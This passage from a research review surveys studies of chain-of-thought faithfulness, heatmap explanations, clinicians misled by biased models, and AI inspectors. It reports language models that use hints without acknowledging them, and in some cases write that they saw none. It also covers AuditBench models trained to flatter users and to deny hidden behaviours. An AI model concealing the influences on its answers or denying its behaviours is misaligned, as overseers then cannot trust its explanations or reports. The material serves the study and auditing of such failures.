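| An automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. With the professor hint, for example, reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds passes the phrase search, but a judge may decide that it does not disclose any reliance on the hint. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8% when judged by Sonnet, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.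 Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but in both of these studies models failed to acknowledge a substantial share of the hints that influenced them.

### Current models

Most users see only the final answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, on questions that included a user's suggestion. They told each model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer relied on.

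They also asked each question four times without the suggestion, which guards against chance changes in the answer better than Young's single comparison does. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four tries without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four tries without it.

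Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. It was therefore right about 71% of the first kind and 35% of the second, for an average of 53%, barely better than the 50% a model would get by never crediting anything. No model averaged higher than GPT-5.5, which scored 66% by crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

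AI agents also pick up cues from material they open with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as their politics, and then asked a question on which people disagree. When an answer matched the person's preferences, they counted how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them.

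In every model, this happened less often when the information came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. It also happened less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Failure to read the cues probably doesn't explain this, since the 11 models that Gema and colleagues asked to identify the preferences were right more than 80% of the time.

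It is less certain that the cue influenced each of these answers. Every scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. The models matched it between 43% and 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model had taken a firm position without the cue.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four fifths of selected decisions, but models acknowledged the framing in only 20% to 68% of cases. Their explanations also emphasised factors that had little influence. Part of the problem may be that a change in framing is harder to name than a changed number.

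### Searching for cues that nobody inserted

All these tests use cues that the researchers chose. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice for decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. As in Ravuru and Srivastava's work on text classifiers, a language model proposes the cues:

1. The language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and lists properties that might affect a decision.
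2. It edits many applications to produce pairs, one version with the property and one without. A judge model rejects properties whose edits change too much else, which removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. If the reasoning cites the property in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions, the search drops that property.
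4. A statistical test, corrected for the number of properties, checks whether the decisions changed more often in one direction than in the other.

The search found unmentioned cues in all seven models tested, which date from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of a minority religion than for those of a majority one. Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 points although the job didn't require Spanish.

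Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search method by instructing a model to favour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

Because some decisions change by chance, the 30% threshold can class a cue as unmentioned even if the model cites it every time it matters. For religion, the size and significance of the effect imply that roughly 350 of 2,500 pairs had different decisions, with about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority one. If chance produced 130 changes in each direction, religion caused only about 90. A model that cited religion in all 90 would cite it in about a quarter of the 350 pairs, which is below the threshold. The actual figure was 12.4%, so Claude's reasoning probably omitted religion in many cases where it mattered.

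The search can also miss a misleading explanation. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the decision. By the study's definition, a model that calls a property irrelevant has still cited it, so the search would drop a cue that the tested model dismissed but used anyway. The search also cannot find a cue that the language model never proposes.

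### Training models to disclose cues

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that reveals a cue's effect. A second model reads the question, reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the rewritten version becomes a training example.

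One question was whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and gave reasons other than the user's view. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but that it would adjust its response to the user's view.

On a set of sentence pairs, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to cues that were not in the training data, though hardly at all to cues against an option. A score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

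In the doughnut example, the model still gave the answer the user suggested. Chua and colleagues instead trained GPT-3.5 to resist cues. They paired prompts that contained a user's suggestion with reasoning written without it. This training reduced the suggestion's effect by 86% on new tasks, and the effects of eight other cues by 37% on average.

A model that learns to disclose cues in its reasoning does not necessarily disclose them in its final answer. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, where it then distinguished suggestions that influenced its answer from those that did not with an average accuracy of 74%. In its final answers, accuracy stayed at 50%.

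They then trained the final line directly, using labels from their repeated questions, and accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Among answers that agreed with the user's suggestion, accuracy rose from 49% to 77%, which suggests the model had learned more than to credit the user whenever the two agreed. The training examples have to be varied, because after training on user suggestions alone, the model's accuracy for information from tools fell from 72% to 53%.

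### What an omission can mean

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) treats omissions like these as evidence that written reasoning can be plausible but untrustworthy. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that leaves out the hint may only be incomplete. There are several possible causes for such an omission, and different experiments provide evidence about each.

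A model may have no access to the relevant part of its own processing. It can read a hint without being able to tell what it would have answered otherwise. This can't explain every omission from a final answer, because the information is often already in the reasoning. In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Zhou and colleagues' trained models must also have had some information that predicted a suggestion's influence, though this may have been only how unsure they were about the question. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models observe their own processing.

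Another possibility is that the written reasoning does not drive the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham and colleagues, tests this by rewording the reasoning or replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been a rationalisation. But a capable model may keep its answer because it can solve the problem without writing anything down, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests.

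Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a hint can raise the probability p of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose p is 0.1 with the original question and reasoning, and rises to 0.4 when the researchers substitute reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint. The indirect effect is then 0.3, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was above zero on every task for all three small models tested. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer key in data tags, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right options. Reasoning can therefore help produce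 an answer without revealing the source of its conclusion.

The cue may also have seemed too unimportant to mention. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. For the professor's suggestion, this chance reached almost 90% at k = 16 in one of the three small models and stayed below 50% in the other two. They take the increase as a sign that the explanations were incomplete. But if each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user who reads only one response would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the data tags and black squares, extra responses made little difference in the small models. The exact rates are uncertain because the model that judged the responses often misjudged whether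 they mentioned the hint.

When Zhou and colleagues told models to name a suggestion only if the answer would change without it, average accuracy rose from 49% to 51% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 80% to 72% for Qwen3-14B. The clear instruction didn't solve the problem, which suggests that models omit cues for reasons other than the cues seeming unimportant. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also cites cases in which models went beyond omitting a hint they used and wrote that they saw none.

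The kind of cue seems to affect how often models acknowledge it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### When the task requires written reasoning

Most hint experiments use questions that a model can answer without writing anything down, especially when the prompt contains the answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. When a task is complex enough, the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, so they should be more informative. In a long calculation, for example, later steps depend on intermediate results the model wrote down.

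Arcuschin and colleagues accept that the reasoning may be necessary in such cases but point out that it can leave out something the model used. An unstated cue can affect how the model weighs the facts it writes down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it once as an insurmountable problem and once as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

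## Studies of people who look for the cue with an explanation

An explanation reveals a cue only if somebody reads it correctly. Cardozo and colleagues found that explanations can contain information that people can't see. User studies test whether people notice a cue and whether noticing it changes what they do.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the optimistic case for explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

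The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight pictures and wrong about two, one of a wolf without snow and one of a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered the questions again.

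The explanations came from LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For a picture, it hides different segments in each copy, then displays the ones that most supported the model's answer.

Before they saw the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

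Ribeiro and colleagues had similar success with non-experts. They trained two classifiers to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out texts but 57.3% on new websites, because it used cues such as authors' names. The second, trained without many of those cues, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers were good at choosing the one that would do better in the real world. A developer going by held-out accuracy would have chosen the other. But most developers don't have a cleaner version of their model for comparison.

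### A faulty model and no warning

Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar explanations of reliant and normal models are, and also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious cues.

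Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores, influential training examples or just the model's predictions. These were the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
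| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the methods. Even with a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, and only when the cue was visible.

The explanations may have had some effect, since the faulty model's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 2 or 3 with each kind. But people who saw training examples also gave the normal model a 3, so those examples did not help them tell the two models apart.

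The apparent success of concept scores is uncertain. Among participants shown these scores, the warning lowered the median rating by one point for both the normal and the faulty model, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning may have made these participants more suspicious in general without making them better at recognising a faulty model, but medians of whole-number ratings are too coarse to tell.

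### Why the two studies disagree

Snow fills much of a picture and is easy to name. Nearly half of the students had mentioned it before they saw any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues used a small tag, stripes and a blurred background as cues. The blur is especially hard to notice, even for someone looking at the right part of the picture.

The ten wolf and husky pictures also contained a strong hint, because they included one wolf without snow and one husky with snow, and the classifier got only those two wrong. In the training set, every wolf picture had snow and no husky picture did, so a random sample of similar data would have contained no such exceptions.

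The husky study had no control group. At least 13 students mentioned snow only the second time they were asked, which is a large change, but by then they had also looked at the same pictures twice. Some might have thought of snow on a second look without any explanation. The dog study had a group that saw only predictions, so its researchers could separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of looking at the pictures.

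Finally, the students had to say how the classifier told the animals apart, which prompted them to guess a cue, whereas the main result of the dog study was whether people would recommend the model. Someone can notice a cue and still recommend the model, or reject it for an unrelated reason. The recommendations are therefore more comparable to the students' trust in the classifier, which fell from 37% to 11%.

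*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes later experiments, with 1,150 participants, that included the missing controls. The first used a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. Participants saw its answers on five practice pictures, then had to predict its answers on seven new ones. During practice, some saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw a map of whatever stands out in the picture, computed without the classifier. People who saw these maps, which carried no information about the classifier, predicted its answers less well than people who saw no explanation. This matters for real heatmaps because, in the watermark experiments of *Feature salience*, they often depended more on how the picture looked than on what the network had learned.

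### Clinicians and biased models

Doctors usually use a model as one source of advice when they judge a patient. A 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They had no advice for the first two cases, AI predictions for the next six, and advice from a hypothetical colleague for the last. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the AI predictions.

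Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had trained this model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

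Without AI advice, the clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The advice changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians with heatmaps were 1.5 percentage points more accurate than those without when the model was sound, and 2.2 points more accurate when it was biased. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, the second difference should have been much larger. Without heatmaps, clinicians lost accuracy with the biased model mostly by diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, and heatmaps did little to correct this.

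The researchers had expected clinicians to notice such obviously misplaced heatmaps. But the heatmap gave only a location. A clinician had to know that the colours showed what the model had used, notice that they lay over bone, work out that bone reveals age, and conclude that the score was weak evidence about the lungs. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

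*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, may also have played a part. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. If wrong advice can outweigh what a specialist sees in the image, a heatmap beside the advice may not be enough to counter it.

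The clinicians in Jabbour's study answered an online survey and were younger than average. Nobody had asked them to audit the model, so the result does not show that a developer looking for shortcuts would miss them in the same heatmaps.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Opinions and decisions both improved in several studies of explanations based on examples or concepts. The reviewers consider the evidence methodologically fragile.

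### Reassurance from a plausible heatmap

The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw heatmaps that highlighted implausible places. A heatmap that highlights a plausible place can mislead through *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a model is equally likely to use signs of disease in the lungs or the image grain of a particular scanner. If heatmaps are brightest over the lungs for 90% of images when a model uses signs of disease, and for 80% when it uses image grain, seeing one such heatmap should raise the probability that the model uses signs of disease from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). A radiologist who was hoping for that heatmap will probably feel much more reassured than this small increase justifies.

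Adding more explanations doesn't necessarily help. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) observed people using a dashboard with several kinds of explanation for a model's predictions. One participant ranked the features from curves showing how the output changes with each feature, although such curves don't directly support a ranking, and then used a feature importance chart to confirm it. Another could not make sense of the importance chart and relied on the curves alone. Participants treated apparent agreement between explanations as confirmation and sometimes disregarded explanations that conflicted with what they already thought.

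Even when a heatmap and a ranking of training examples really do agree, their agreement can be weak evidence, because both may fail to separate the disease from the scanner. Editing the image makes it harder for the radiologist to see only what they hope to see, because they can decide beforehand what change in the output would count against the model.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) hypothesizes that heatmaps give people a stronger sense of having learned something than bar charts with the same information. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

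### Displays that name the feature

People do better when the display names the unwanted feature and states its effect. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw seven decisions by a loan model that favoured men. Two of the applicants, a man and a woman, matched on every other feature but received different decisions.

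Each group saw a different display of how the applicant's features had affected the decision. Comprehension scores averaged 39.0 for displays that stated the size and direction of each feature's effect and 23.5 for displays that left users to infer them. In a controlled comparison, stating the effects also made people perceive more bias, by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias.

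One of the less successful displays plotted how the model's output would change if a single feature changed and the others stayed the same. Such plots show almost directly how much the model relies on a feature, yet people who saw them perceived the least bias and trusted the model most. These people had to work out for themselves what the plots implied.

The task was easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because sex was one of only five features, each labelled by name, and the survey asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors. These participants were therefore more like the warned group in the dog study.

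### AI systems as inspectors

An AI system can examine far more inputs than a person can. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that looks for the cues an image model relies on. The agent proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and writes a conclusion. It then checks the conclusion on new pictures with and without the cue, and starts again if the image model's scores don't differ as expected.

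Researchers used 130 image models with built-in reliance on cues to test an agent that checks its own work. Its conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check their work. It also found previously unreported cues in widely used models. For example, YOLOv8, which detects objects in street scenes, relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians.

The inspector did worse on models with unusual preferences, such as one that recognised aprons better on men than on women. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations led to confirmation bias. Among five models that responded to either of two cues, the inspector found both cues in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

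AI systems that read explanations instead of running tests can be misled much as people are. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) asked AI judges to assess answers to questions about images. The judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanations, and 57.5% when each answer came with a plain explanation.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested which tools help an AI inspector find something it has not been told to look for. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny them when asked. Finding these behaviours is similar to finding unintended cues, although the behaviours were trained in deliberately. The inspector, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

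With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings and collected the audited model's continuations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the inspector. Sometimes the inspector hardly used the tool, could not tell the evidence from the noise, or failed to guess correctly from it. The clinicians had a similar difficulty with heatmaps over bone.

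It is not yet clear how well such results apply to behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can depend a lot on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but gave much smaller gains on models trained on examples of it.
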